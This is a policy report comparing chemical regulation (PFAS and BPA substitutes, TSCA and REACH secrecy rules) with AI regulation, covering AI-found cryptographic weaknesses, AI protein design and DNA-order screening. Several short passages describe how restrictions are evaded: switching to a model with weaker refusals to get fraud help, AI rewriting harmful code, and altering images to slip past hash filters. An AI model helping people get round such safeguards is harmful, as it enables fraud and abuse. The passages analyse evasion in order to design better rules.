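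Measurements in wildlife give a rough idea of how much the phase-outs achieved. Researchers who tested pilot whale tissue archived in the Faroe Islands found that four older PFAS accounted for most of the fluorine in organic compounds in the whales' bodies. Levels of these four peaked in the mid-2010s and had fallen by more than 60% by 2023, according to North Carolina Sea Grant's *PFAS What the Whales Show* (2026). Mongabay's *PFAS forever chemicals are falling in North Atlantic whales after phaseout* (2026) reports that levels of at least one replacement rose steadily over two decades.

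The replacement chemicals as a whole did not accumulate substantially in the open ocean, the whale study's senior author, Elsie Sunderland, said in Mongabay's *Lower levels of PFAS forever chemicals in North Atlantic whales* (2026). She asked where they had gone. They may be collecting on land and near coasts, where a study of ocean whales would not detect them.

A study of roe deer livers from 1998 to 2022 found a similar pattern on land. PFOS fell by more than 98%, while PFNA, a related chemical that has faced fewer restrictions, doubled. Total PFAS still fell sharply, according to the James Hutton Institute's *Study into roe deer livers between 1998 and 2022 finds decline*. In both studies, substitution offset only part of the reduction. Neither result shows how toxic the remaining mixture is, since a small amount of one PFAS could do more harm than a larger amount of another.

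### Whether the law or the companies are to blame

Dosunmu and colleagues argue that chemical law itself helps cause regrettable substitution. Regulators deal with substances one at a time, and REACH registers them before anyone has evaluated them in detail. Once a danger becomes public, regulators also keep phase-out periods short to end it quickly, which leaves companies little time to develop something really different. A longer period would give them that time but prolong exposure to a chemical known to be harmful.

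Cordner, Allgeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Regrettable for whom?*, prefer the term "detrimental substitution" because "regrettable" suggests an unlucky accident. They studied the switch from PFOA to GenX through interviews, lawsuits, regulatory documents and industry papers, and concluded that the result was foreseeable. Companies had a financial incentive to choose GenX, the law had loopholes, and regulators held back from using their powers.

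The two accounts agree about the loopholes but differ over how far companies acted in ignorance, which affects the remedy. If companies don't know that a replacement is harmful, a duty to test it first should help. If they do know, a testing duty could still fail unless regulators can see all the results and punish concealment. Manufacturers hid evidence about older PFAS for years, so we can't safely assume ignorance, but that doesn't establish what they knew about each new PFAS.

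Dosunmu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people from industry, government, consultancies, universities and other organisations about how to prevent the problem. The researchers themselves propose that REACH demand more data on any alternative to a restricted or highly hazardous chemical, however little of it a company makes. This would close the tonnage gap, but it would also make small-volume products more expensive, including safer ones. Regulators would also have to know which substances were replacements, and a company could describe its new chemical simply as a coating without mentioning what it replaced. A rule based on similarity avoids that difficulty because the regulator doesn't need to know why the company chose the chemical.

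### Restricting a whole group

A group restriction covers a family of similar products instead of one named member. It can apply to members not yet on sale, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by switching to another molecule in the family.

The EU first restricted PFOS in 2006 and then restricted other PFAS a few at a time. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS* (2026) puts the number of PFAS at about 10,000, of which companies make and use more than 1,400. If regulators restricted ten a year, they would need 140 years to cover those in use now.

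In February 2023, ECHA published a proposal from five national authorities to restrict PFAS as a group. The proposal covers around 14,000 chemicals, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, though counts of PFAS vary, partly because definitions differ. It received more than 5,600 comments. In August 2025, the authorities published a revised version that considered alternatives to a full ban, such as time-limited exemptions and continued use under strict controls.

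ECHA's risk committee backed EU-wide action on 2 March 2026 and wanted conditions on any exemptions, including PFAS management plans for each site, consumer labels and emissions reports. The committee on social and economic effects adopted its final opinion on 19 November, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026) reports that this committee supported a ban with specific exceptions. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for the legislation. The restriction is not yet law, and the Commission and the member states still have to decide its terms.

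The main objection to a group restriction is that it can cover harmless or essential members. Some PFAS build up in the body much more than others, and scientists have toxicity data on only a few. Certain medical devices depend on PFAS that have no substitute. Even researchers who want to end most uses of PFAS consider it impractical to ban them all at once.

Supporters of a group rule reply that the vast majority of PFAS persist in the environment, and that persistence is a good reason for caution when nobody can remove a chemical after its harm becomes clear. This argument is stronger for PFAS than for a family of chemicals that share only a general structure. It justifies stopping avoidable releases, but a hospital might still reasonably accept a persistent material in a life-sustaining device.

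Exemptions for essential uses address part of the objection, but people disagree about which uses are essential. In one survey, EU citizens generally prioritized safety uses over recreation and cosmetics, with large differences within and between countries. An exemption can also remove a company's reason to look for a substitute, so a time limit makes sense where a replacement seems possible.

With a group restriction, regulators don't have to prove that each chemical is dangerous, but they do have to study many different uses to decide on exemptions. ECHA (2026) lists eight sectors, including printing, machinery and military uses, that its committees took into account but did not evaluate in detail.

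Enforcement may also be weak. The EU's auditors found that a third of member states did not check compliance with the PFAS restrictions already in force. Inspectors could at least screen products for total organic fluorine, as the whale researchers did with tissue, instead of testing for thousands of separate substances.

### Variants of banned AI outputs

AI makes it easier to find a variant of a banned molecule. Suppose a molecule has ten places where a chemist can attach any of five small groups of atoms. There are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible versions. Most will be useless or impossible to make, but software can rank them before anyone tries to make one. A regulator that added 100 molecules a year to its banned list could not keep up with the designs, although a company would still have to make and sell each product.

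The instructions given to the software also matter. If a company asks for a molecule that works like BPA without activating the oestrogen receptor, the software may propose one that activates PPARγ. The molecule would meet the request, but the result would be the same mistake that human chemists made. The company could add PPARγ to the tests, but the next molecule might cause some other harm that the tests don't cover.

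The same tools can help prevent bad substitutions. Companies such as pesticide makers already use computer models and quick laboratory tests to discard risky candidates before paying for full studies. A regulator could check likely replacements for a chemical in the same way before announcing a ban. Escher warns against relying too heavily on a negative result, because chemicals that dissolve poorly in water may never reach the cells in a test at a high enough concentration.

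Files are even easier to vary than molecules. A simple filter recognises a banned image by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Changing one pixel changes an exact fingerprint, although other kinds of fingerprint can recognise near-copies. Someone can also ask an AI system for a new image of the same person. A list of known files would miss it, but a rule against sexual images made without the subject's consent would still apply. Companies that screen genetic orders face a similar problem, as do regulators when copies of a banned image app appear.

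AI can rewrite a harmful program so that it does the same thing with different code, so a ban on the original file would achieve very little. A ban on what the program does would be harder to evade, but it could cover software that security teams use to test their own systems. Lawmakers would need to consider whether the person running the program had permission, which nobody can learn from the code alone.

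### Switching to another AI model

Rules on models can cause substitution too. If a government restricts one named model, people who use it can switch to a competitor's model or run an open-weight model on their own computers. For a company whose software sends requests to a model over the internet, switching may take an afternoon of programming and some testing, which is far less work than rebuilding a chemical plant.

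The model that replaces a restricted one may have weaker safeguards, or its developer may have tested it less. Suppose a restricted model refuses 99% of requests for help with fraud and its replacement refuses 80%. If users send 10,000 such requests to the replacement instead, the number that succeed rises from 100 to 2,000. The restriction would have made fraud easier, even though use of the restricted model had fallen to zero.

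Substitution does less damage when the replacement lacks the dangerous ability. If only one model can plan a complicated cyberattack, restricting it removes that ability until another developer catches up. A few months' delay could be valuable, mainly if software companies used the time to repair security flaws before the next model arrived.

A regulator therefore has to look at harm across all models, including those the rule doesn't cover. The whale study is a useful example because it measured total organic fluorine as well as the PFAS that regulators had named. A government could count fraud cases or break-ins before and after an AI restriction. The count would be imperfect, since victims don't always report crimes and other things change at the same time, but it would be more informative than the number of people who stopped using one model.

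A rule that covers all models above a compute threshold is a form of group restriction. It keeps users from avoiding the rule by switching to another large model within the government's reach. They could still switch to a capable model below the threshold, such as o1-mini, or to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A rule on developers would cover a company's next model as well as its current one, but users could still switch to a developer the rule doesn't cover.

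### Rules by name, structure, function and effect

The way lawmakers define what they are restricting largely determines how easily a variant escapes the restriction. They can name a single product, or they can define a group of products by structure, function (the job the products do for the user) or harmful effect. For an AI model, structure could mean its size or the computation used to train it.

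| Basis of the rule | Chemical example | AI example | What can escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | A ban on BPA | A ban on one named model | A close relative |
| Structure | A ban on all bisphenols | Duties for models above a compute threshold | A harmful product outside the family |
| Function | A ban on all colour developers in till receipts | A ban on apps that undress people in photos | A product sold for one purpose and used for another |
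| Effect | A ban on chemicals that activate the oestrogen receptor | A ban on sexual images of real people without their consent | A harm that the rule doesn't mention or a test doesn't detect |

Rules based on chemical structure are quick to apply. A chemist can tell whether a molecule is a bisphenol without a long animal study, and a rule restricting bisphenols covers new ones that nobody has tested. But it would also cover a harmless bisphenol if someone found one, and it would miss a harmful substance from another family.

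Rules based on a product's effect are harder to evade by changing its design, because a variant that does the same harm is still covered. But someone has to find the effect first. A ban on chemicals that activate the oestrogen receptor would have missed the replacements that activated PPARγ. Testing every chemical for every effect would also create long queues like those the EPA already has. A product's function is often easier to observe than its harm, but a rule based on function can block useful products that do the same job safely.

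EU food packaging law restricts bisphenols based on both their structure and their effects. Besides BPA, it covers other bisphenols that have an official EU classification for certain hazards. Harmless bisphenols can therefore stay in use, but so can dangerous ones until they are classified. That may take a long time, since Escher counts about 4,400 official classifications, compared with 350,000 chemicals in the EU's inventory.

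Srebny and colleagues would reverse the burden of proof for close relatives of BPA. A chemical with similar results in the cell tests would face the same restrictions as BPA until someone proved that it deserved different treatment. This is the best arrangement for a family in which several members have already proved harmful, because the restrictions apply before the long studies are finished and a company with a safer molecule has a reason to pay for the evidence that would get them lifted.

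The same arrangement would be less reliable for AI models. A law could presume that every model above a compute threshold is dangerous and let developers show otherwise, but their tests could miss a dangerous ability. The law would also need a separate rule for small models that have shown such an ability. For sexual images of real people, lawmakers can base the rule on effect alone, because changing the file or the model doesn't remove the harm.

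## Trade secrets and what the public can check

Scientists can warn people about a close relative of a harmful chemical only if they know which chemical a company is using. In the United States they often don't know this, because TSCA lets companies keep many chemical names secret.

### What a company can hide under TSCA

TSCA protects confidential business information (CBI), which companies give EPA and EPA may not publish. A company that spent years developing a coating would lose much of its advantage if a competitor could read the formula in a public file. Companies may also volunteer more information to a regulator that keeps their secrets.

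A company can claim confidentiality for a chemical's exact name, production method, quantity and customers, and for the recipe of the final product. It must also give EPA a public copy of the filing without these details. If the name is secret, the public version of the TSCA Inventory gives only a generic name, such as "substituted aromatic amine", which could describe thousands of molecules.

Health and safety studies get less protection. EPA can publish them, apart from details that would reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions in a mixture. But a study is hard to use if readers don't know what it tested. Suppose EPA publishes a study in which a "substituted aromatic amine" damaged rats' livers. A chemist who doesn't know the structure can't easily look for the substance in a river, and a doctor can't tell whether a patient handles it at work. Nobody outside EPA can use the study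 for read-across, which depends on comparing two known molecules. A manufacturer looking for a safer ingredient might choose this one by mistake.

In 2009, GAO reported that companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95% of new-chemical notices. A notice counted even if the company withheld only a customer's identity, so this figure doesn't show how many new chemicals had secret names. The Inventory is a better guide to names. In February 2019, EPA counted 40,655 chemicals in active use and published the names of 32,898. It listed the other 7,757, or 19%, only by generic names.

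Nobody knows how many of the older claims were justified. EPA could challenge a claim, but it told GAO in 2005 that it didn't have the resources to challenge large numbers of them, and GAO found in 2013 that EPA still didn't do so routinely. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, reads an old consultants' report on TSCA's first decade as documenting a "rampant rise" in illegitimate claims. Companies did have an incentive to make such claims, because marking a page as confidential took almost no effort and EPA would probably never ask why.

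The secrecy also kept information from other officials. State agencies wanted it for emergency plans, so that they could alert fire crews to highly toxic substances at a factory, but GAO found in 1994 that EPA couldn't share much of what it collected. This was the hardest part of the system to defend, because fire crews don't compete with chemical companies. Since 2016, state officials, doctors and emergency crews have been able to obtain confidential data under certain conditions.

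### The 2016 changes and the first expiry dates

The 2016 amendment made companies give reasons for most confidentiality claims. EPA now has to review almost all claims that hide a chemical's name, and at least a quarter of the others, within 90 days. Most claims also expire after ten years unless EPA extends them.

Companies don't have to justify some confidentiality claims, including those for customer lists, production volumes and manufacturing processes. These claims never expire, according to *TSCA CBI Re-substantiation*, a guide for companies by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The time limit also applies only to claims made since the amendment, so files from the previous forty years don't become public automatically, but Congress ordered a separate review of the chemical names kept secret on the Inventory.

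The first claims reached their expiry date on 22 June 2026. EPA had set out the procedure that January in *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims*, and its first public list covered claims due to expire by 31 July. EPA must notify the company at least 60 days before a claim expires, and the company must request an extension at least 30 days before. Each extension lasts ten years, and the Act doesn't limit the number of extensions.

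A company that misses the deadline loses its protection without further warning. But if EPA sends its notice late or doesn't finish its review in time, the information stays secret until EPA does so, according to its *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). EPA must review every extension request, not just a sample, and it rarely met its 90-day deadline for new chemicals. If it falls behind here too, protection will last longer than ten years in practice.

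For anything except a chemical's name, a company can also ask EPA to rely on the reasons it gave originally instead of giving new ones. For example, it might have written in 2016 that no competitor knew what the product was for, but by 2026 several competitors could have bought the product and worked that out.

The rule for names is stricter. Each secret name has a single expiry date, based on the first claim EPA approved, so a second manufacturer can't restart the ten years by making its own claim.

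Claims have begun to expire, starting with those that companies made just after the amendment, according to Beveridge & Diamond. The public will see the effects gradually, because each claim expires ten years after it was filed. Companies will presumably try hardest to extend the claims they value most.

### What REACH publishes and makes companies share

*Chemical Regulation*, GAO's 2007 comparison of REACH with the US Toxic Substances Control Act, found that REACH requires companies to disclose more, including basic properties such as melting and boiling points, and restricts what they can claim as confidential. ECHA publishes much of each registration dossier free on its website. Anyone can look up a substance's official hazard classification, toxicity test results and advice on safe use. Companies can ask ECHA to withhold certain items, such as study summaries, if they explain how publication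 would harm them. Exact tonnages, customers and the full composition of mixtures normally stay secret.

Outsiders usually see a summary of each study rather than the laboratory's full report. A toxicologist can find out that a company reported no liver damage at a certain dose, but can't check the results for each animal. Publication therefore makes it easier to find missing studies than mistakes in the studies a company filed.

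REACH also makes companies share test data. A company that wants to register a substance must first ask ECHA whether anyone has already registered it. If a study on vertebrate animals exists, the newcomer may not repeat it. The owner has to share the study, and the newcomer pays part of the cost. For example, if four companies split the cost of a €100,000 study equally and a fifth joins on the same terms, the fifth pays €20,000 and each of the others gets €5,000 back. If the companies can't agree on a price, ECHA can let the newcomer use the study, and the owners can claim their share through the courts. Twelve years after a study summary is filed, other companies can use it for their registrations without paying.

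This protects the money a company spent on a study without hiding the result. It works less well for a chemical's name or recipe, because a competitor who learns those can copy the product without needing the study.

### Whether outputs are easier to check than models

Some supporters of output rules argue that outputs are easier to check than models because outputs are public, but only some outputs are. Anyone can watch a video on a public website, save a copy and compare it with other footage, and the person it shows can say whether the events happened. If a fake video circulates in a private group chat, the victim may never see it.

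How much of a program the public can check depends on how the programmer distributes it. Anyone can read the code of an open-source program. Many commercial programs reach customers only in a form that computers can run but people can't easily read, so customers can test what the program does but can't easily see how it works. A program that runs on the company's own servers is even harder to check, because customers see only its output.

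The argument is weakest for an industrial chemical whose name is secret. A laboratory could buy a product and analyse it, but that costs money and requires some reason to suspect the product. An AI-designed solvent could be widely sold without its structure appearing in any public document. Patents help a little, since a company that patents a molecule must publish its structure, but a patent may list hundreds of related molecules without identifying the one being sold.

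Even a published output can be hard to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, compares two attacks on methods of protecting data. An AI model found both attacks. One ran in a few hours, so anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The other offered a subtle improvement in speed, which is much harder to confirm. A proof that a computer can verify would help, but a human expert would still have to check that it proved the right statement.

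Models vary just as much in what outsiders can check. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study it for months. With a commercial chatbot, outsiders can ask as many questions as they can afford but can't examine its parameters or training data. They can't test an unreleased model at all. A regulator with legal powers could inspect any of these models, just as it could learn the secret name of a chemical. Whether the public can check something therefore depends more on what the law makes companies disclose than on whether that thing is an output or a model.

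### Redactions in AI safety documents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit their models' most serious risks. A developer may black out parts of it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years.

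SB 53's redaction rules are weaker than TSCA's. EPA receives the complete filing and reviews most claims to hide a chemical's name, whereas SB 53 leaves the full text with the developer and doesn't require any agency to approve the redactions. The redactions also don't expire. If a developer removes a model's score on a hacking test and cites security, a reader can't tell whether the score might help criminals choose a model or embarrass the company in front of investors.

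A developer can also avoid redactions by writing vaguely. If it promises only "appropriate tests" before release, its framework has nothing to redact, but readers learn less from it than from a detailed framework with ten lines blacked out. A regulator that only counted redactions would therefore reward developers for being vague.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the internet domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content. For data licensed privately from copyright holders, developers only have to disclose that they have such licences and what type of content the licences cover.

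A newspaper could learn from the summary that a developer had collected a lot from its website, but not which articles. That may be enough to start talks about payment. The summary is much less useful for safety, because a list of domains wouldn't reveal whether the model had learned from laboratory instructions for growing a dangerous virus. A complete list would reveal that, but it would also let competitors copy the developer's choice of data and might direct an attacker to the instructions. The developer could give the complete list to a regulator in confidence, as chemical companies do with secret chemical names.

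### Secrecy for profit and secrecy for safety

Withholding the name of a solvent mainly protects a company's profits, because the name may help a competitor. Secrecy mainly protects the public when the information, such as a recipe for nerve gas, may help someone commit murder. A company has an interest in confusing the two, because public safety sounds like a better reason for secrecy than profit.

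The problem came up in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank details private. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers had found with an AI model. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attacks didn't affect any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them without putting anyone's data at risk.

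Later discoveries did affect systems in use. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of weaknesses in some current cryptography, though these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA didn't specify which systems were affected (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026).

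Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly reported them to the government. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

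Withholding the methods clearly protects the public, because replacing cryptography takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing it in their own systems only in the first half of 2027, and a small hospital or water company may take much longer. The reason for withholding the dates is less obvious. Dates might help a foreign agency estimate how hard the weaknesses are to find, but they would also show how long the companies knew about the weaknesses before the public did.

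Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure when people need time to repair their systems, but opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a financial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

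The joint statement cites Goldwasser's point that slowing research won't stop adversaries. Anonymous sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their AI-based cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less certain that every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. Restricting access and improving security would reduce that danger without stopping the research. A pause would reduce it further by leaving fewer new findings to steal, but defenders would also learn of fewer weaknesses.

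The Jerusalem Post reports that the NSA is considering more permanent restrictions. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any significant finding first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But the NSA also eavesdrops on foreign communications, so it might want to leave a weakness unfixed for its own use after the public would benefit from a repair. An agency without that conflict of interest would be a better judge of when to publish.

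Outsiders can sometimes check a secret discovery without learning how it works. If a company could forge digital signatures, independent cryptographers could give it a public key and ask for a forged signature in return. A correct forgery would prove that the attack worked without revealing the method. This test wouldn't work for a weakness that the company hadn't yet turned into a working attack. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Experts would have to see the mathematics to check that claim.

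The two kinds of secrecy also need different time limits. A trade secret can expire on a fixed date, as most do under TSCA. A fixed date would work poorly for a security weakness, because publishing it is dangerous until people have repaired their systems and useful to researchers afterwards. A regulator could instead review the secret every few months and publish it once the important systems were safe.

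Governments can keep their own decisions secret too. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the cooperation over cryptography. Some of the evidence probably has to stay secret, but the government could publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how many it held back. EPA publishes similar figures for new chemicals without revealing any secret names.

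## AI-designed molecules

Existing law covers molecules better than any other AI output, because the rules for chemicals and medicines apply to a substance regardless of who or what designed it. A company must take a new molecule through several reviews before selling it. Someone making a poison in secret will avoid most of these reviews, so governments have also begun to regulate orders for the materials.

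### From design to market

Suppose a detergent company uses an AI model to design a new enzyme, a protein that breaks down food stains. The model outputs a sequence of letters, one for each amino acid (building block) in the protein. The company orders DNA that codes for this sequence and puts it into microbes, which make a small amount of the enzyme in a laboratory. If the enzyme works, a factory makes it in bulk and the company sells it.

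| Stage | What someone can check | Main rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer design | What the user asks the model for | Mostly the AI developer's own policies |
| Ordering materials | The DNA or chemicals, and the customer | DNA-order screening; controls on certain chemical ingredients |
| Laboratory work | The experiment and the people doing it | Conditions on research funding; workplace safety law |
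| Production | Safety data and likely exposure | A premanufacture notice under TSCA; a registration dossier under REACH |
| Sale | The product, its label and its uses | Restrictions on chemicals; approval of medicines |

The production gate depends heavily on quantity. A company that made 900 kilograms of the enzyme a year would not have to register it in the EU, and both laws relax their requirements for research. The earlier gates matter more for preventing deliberate misuse, since a few grams of a strong poison can kill people.

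In July 2026, the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-science research, which applies at the laboratory stage. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, on the policy's principles: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research has to monitor risks, and scientists, institutions and funders will be accountable for reporting high-risk work.

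If the detergent company discovers that its enzyme also dissolves blood clots and wants to sell it as a medicine in the United States, it must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results and a plan for testing the enzyme on people. The FDA then has 30 days to stop the trial from starting. After the trials, the company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell the medicine. The EU also requires permission for both the trials and the sale.

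This process is stricter because a medicine is supposed to affect the body. Escher distinguishes such "intentionally potent" chemicals, which authorities must approve for use, from industrial chemicals, whose biological effects are unintended. The world has about 3,000 pharmaceuticals and 4,000 active ingredients in pesticides and similar products, compared with more than 300,000 industrial chemicals, so regulators can examine the smaller group more closely.

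International law on chemical weapons also applies regardless of who designed the molecule. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, so a newly designed one doesn't need a separate ban.

### What AI can design

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task that usually requires specialised biology models. The first test was to design small proteins that bind to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work this way, for example by blocking a receptor on the surface of a cell. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence of binding for five targets.

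OpenAI and the protein company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This is the success rate of a combined system, in which GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes and specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates to test.

RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they are only a rough guide to which system is better. Either rate may be good enough for someone looking for a medicine. At 10.9%, a laboratory that tested 100 designs would expect about eleven to bind, and it might need only one good candidate.

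OpenAI's models did better at redesigning proteins that already worked. They rewrote the binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound to their targets. In another test, 179 of 272 redesigned pieces of therapeutic antibodies (66%) still bound. These tasks were presumably easier because the models started from proteins known to bind.

On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Nobody had yet confirmed that result in a laboratory. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI's account of an earlier specialised protein model, calls computer evaluations of protein models "often of limited value" because a better score may not make the model more useful in practice.

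### A design is not a substance

A design is information that anyone can easily copy or email, but a substance exists only after someone has made it, and it may not behave as predicted. Of OpenAI's 322 designs, 287 showed no binding in the laboratory. The 35 that did bind are still far from being medicines, since a protein that binds to its target may break down too quickly or provoke a dangerous immune reaction.

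Chemistry has a similar gap between proposals and results. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that five types of reaction, applied to a few hundred starting ingredients, could lead to about 10^22 possible solutions. A computer can propose any number of these, but an experiment must still confirm each prediction. Results can also depend on unrecorded factors, such as seasonal changes in a laboratory's conditions or a chemist's skill at a difficult step.

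Most designs are never made, so a rule that applies when someone makes the substance doesn't have to cover them. It also leaves scientists free to discuss and publish most designs, whereas a rule on the designs themselves might not.

Automation is narrowing the gap between designing a molecule and making it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes "self-driving laboratories", in which software selects an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. An early system, Eve, did this for drug discovery. Newer systems connect language models to laboratory equipment, so a user may need less practical skill to turn a design into a substance. King warns that such systems could connect an AI's reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

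An automated laboratory that runs experiments for outside customers could also become a new point of review, because the company operating it can check who the customers are and what they want to make. Such checks would be harder to arrange for a private laboratory with its own robots.

### Whether predictions can replace toxicity tests

AI models can design molecules and also predict their toxicity. A model learns from earlier tests which features of a molecule tend to go with which kinds of harm, then estimates the effects of untested molecules. This could save money and reduce animal testing, and it is fast enough to use on thousands of designs before anyone makes them.

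When a new chemical comes to EPA without test results, the agency's staff usually predict the results themselves. Under the 2016 amendment to TSCA, EPA must consider computer methods before it requires new tests on vertebrates, and the agency extended its list of alternatives to such tests in June 2026.

Under REACH, the company makes the prediction and files it in place of a test. The regulation sets four conditions. The model must be scientifically valid, the substance must be of a kind the model can handle, the result must be adequate for classifying the chemical or assessing its risk, and the company must document the method. But ECHA examines only a fraction of dossiers closely, so a poor prediction may stay on file for years. If predictions become cheaper, companies could file more of the poorly justified alternatives to testing that the German studies found.

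A prediction is most useful for deciding what to test. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 candidate molecules are harmful, and a model flags 80 of them along with 90 harmless ones. If the company drops all 170, the share of harmful molecules among the remaining 830 falls from 10% to 2.4%. The company avoids paying for many tests that harmful molecules would have failed. But 20 harmful molecules remain, all rated as safe by the model, so the company still has to test any molecule it wants to sell.

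A toxicity prediction is less reliable if the designer used the same model to guide the search. Software that looks for the lowest predicted toxicity will find some molecules that are safe and others that the model wrongly predicts are safe. The low score is then very weak evidence of safety, because the software selected the molecule for having it. A regulator could reduce this problem by checking the molecule with a model that the designer hadn't used.

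The properties of new kinds of molecules are also the hardest to predict, because the model has few similar examples to learn from. Predictions may work quite well for an AI-designed molecule that differs only slightly from a well-studied solvent, but they may not for one with an unfamiliar structure. That structure could be the reason a company wants the molecule.

Some of the training data are misleading too. Escher points out that large American testing programmes usually stopped at a certain concentration and labelled a chemical non-toxic if it had shown no effect by then. Some of these chemicals would have had an effect at a higher concentration. A prediction model trained on these labels would tend to wrongly classify similar chemicals as non-toxic.

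Escher is more optimistic about predicting baseline toxicity, which is the minimum harm a chemical does and comes mainly from its buildup in the membranes around and inside cells. These predictions are often reliable and can fill data gaps for chemicals that are difficult to test. However, they give only a lower limit on toxicity, because a chemical with low baseline toxicity may still damage DNA or interfere with a hormone.

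A computer prediction also applies to the molecule as designed, but a factory's product may contain leftover ingredients and by-products. Only a test of that product would detect harm from these impurities.

Predictions can therefore reduce testing, mainly by removing bad candidates early and by estimating simple properties of familiar kinds of molecules. But they are weak evidence that a new kind of molecule is safe over many years of exposure. Regulators could reasonably restrict a molecule that is predicted to be harmful until the company pays for a test, and still require important tests for a molecule that is predicted to be safe.

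### Screening DNA orders

Safety data don't help against someone who wants a molecule because it is harmful. For proteins and other biological products, the best place to stop them is probably the company that makes the DNA. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe DNA synthesis as the main chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical genetic material.

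The supplier uses software to compare the requested DNA with sequences of concern, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also verifies the customer's identity and, if the software flags the order, checks whether there is a legitimate reason for it. A vaccine laboratory might have a good reason to request DNA that would be alarming in an order from an unknown buyer. Screening is an output rule because it applies to the DNA whether the sequence came from a person, an AI model or nature.

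American companies began voluntarily screening orders for synthetic DNA in the mid-2000s, and the government issued its first guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). A 2024 framework required scientists who received federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders, according to *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

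In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes the main duties:

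- Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

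The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the screening standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern. It will also test screening systems and suppliers, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. This testing is a stronger check than most REACH dossiers get, and it is necessary because lists of known threats can miss redesigned versions of them.

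A university that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy doesn't cover companies, individuals or laboratories that receive no federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no such funding. NIST's duties also depend on funding from Congress, and a later president could change the policy.

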